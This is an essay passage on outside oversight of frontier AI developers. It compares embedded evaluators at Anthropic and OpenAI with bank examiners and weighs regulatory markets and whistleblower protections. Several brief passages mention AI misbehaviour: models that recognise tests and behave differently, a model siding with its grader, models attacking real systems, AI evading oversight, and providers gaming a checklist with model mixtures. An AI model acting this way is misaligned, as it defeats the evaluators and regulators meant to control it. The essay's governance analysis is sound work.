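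They prove that such a scheme can separate good providers from bad ones only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Formally, the set of failing evidence must be closed and convex. Checklists often violate this condition. Suppose a rule requires more than 85% on each of two tasks. One model scores 95% and 80%, another scores 80% and 95%, and both fail. A provider that answers each request with one of them at random averages 87.5% on both tasks and passes. Tightening the rule to exclude that result would also exclude an honest provider whose single model scores 87.5% on both.

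The scheme assumes rational providers who know how good their models are. It also defines compliance by the evidence the regulator observes, so a dangerous model that recognises the test and passes 80% of the time would enter the market along with the good ones.

### Resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervision as a precedent, in an essay quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors,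 so outsiders would see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes, the six METR employees have company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four evaluators, each with its own task. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and gives the fullest account of the terms.

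| | Examiner at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems and staff, by law | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk teams | A few models, their raw chains of thought, and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Choice of people | The supervisor | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI approves each person |
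| Publication | Findings normally stay confidential | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but only about released models |
| Redaction | Not applicable | Set categories; Anthropic decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Power to act | The agency can stop a business, limit growth, replace managers or close the bank | None | None, but disputes can go to a board committee |

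The last row shows the largest difference. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that without such powers she did not know what the evaluators were doing. If a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she said, they look much like an internal compliance department (凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026)). Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision before a release.

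A legal right to information also matters. Obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime, whereas an AI developer that withholds a document from an evaluator may only be breaking an agreement. But legal powers do little if supervisors are slow to use them, as at Silicon Valley Bank. American regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally, and the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked them to reverse this, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

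Bank supervisors' findings are confidential, so the public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings only after it failed. The AI evaluator METR is better placed in this respect because it can publish while there is still time to respond. Its access has already added detail to one company's public statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, much like a bank's choice of the most favourable of several legitimate estimates.

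Publishing findings can replace legal power only if readers can judge those findings. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they covered, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. This makes METR's independence more important.

METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. SE Gyges argues that it is still too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on permission that Anthropic can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are reasons to expect the kind of capture seen among bank examiners, though they do not show that METR has softened any finding.

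In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate when a central fund paid them, the researchers assigned them at random, and engineers rechecked their readings. Funding AI evaluators through donations partly meets the first condition, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. A public body could assign evaluators from an approved list and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. This would require enough qualified people, and there are few outside the AI companies.

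OpenAI's terms are more restrictive where the evidence may matter most. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise in models used only internally. Transluce will test at least one such model at OpenAI but cannot publish the results, though a board committee will receive the unredacted report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. By contrast, a bank examiner who hears a worrying remark from a trader can use her agency's powers to follow it up.

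Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

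### Private regulators with a public licence

Regulatory markets are one way to give outside evaluators legal power without building a large public agency. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed them in 2023. As Mehta summarises the proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that compete to oversee AI developers, and then audits those regulators.

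The proposal depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving those outcomes. If it can't, and developers choose their regulator, competition will favour lenient ones. Rating agencies competed for business from the issuers who paid them, and AIG's supervisor was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw. Assigning regulators at random would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that is supposed to improve them. Regulators' performance is hardest to judge when the aim is to prevent rare disasters, because a careless regulator may have a perfect record for years.

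### Reports from insiders

Employees have exposed frauds in other industries, and those at AI companies can similarly reveal withheld test results, ignored warnings or disabled safeguards. But they have sometimes had strong reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

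California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who found the same evidence might have to rely on more general laws.

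The Act offers whistleblowers no reward. A whistleblower could seek one under the False Claims Act if a developer had deceived the government over a contract, or from the SEC if the developer had misled investors. Neither programme fits a developer that takes a serious risk without defrauding anyone. A reward based on the money recovered would also do little for someone who prevents a disaster, because there would be no loss to recover.

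Insiders are less useful for finding misconduct by the model itself. At Volkswagen, engineers knew about the software because they had written it. A model may learn to behave differently during tests, without anyone at the company intending or noticing it, so there may be no one to report it.

### When the model outmatches its examiners

Banks have long paid skilled staff more than supervisors do, but people on both sides can follow the same argument if they have time. An AI model may become better than its evaluators at the skills they are testing. The evaluators could still measure the results of its actions, but they might not understand its plans or notice a subtle flaw in its work. They will then have to rely more on other AI systems, as they already do when automated graders score tests.

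Danielsson and Uthemann expect something similar in finance. They treat AI as a rational agent that maximises an objective, and predict that it will be able to evade oversight easily. Authorities would have to compete with private firms for the same experts, data and computing power, at prices they are not used to paying. The assumption of a rational agent fits the version of o3 that sided with its grader better than it fits models that attacked real systems because someone had told them they were in a simulation. Overseers have to prepare for both kinds of failure, but penalties or incentives would help only with the first.

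They also warn that if authorities use the same AI as the firms they oversee, both may overlook the same weakness until a crisis exposes it. They recommend running alternative systems from several vendors, trained on different data. This suggests that AI developers should not rely solely on their own models to monitor their other models. But a monitor from another company would need access to confidential training records and chains of thought, which developers are reluctant to show competitors.
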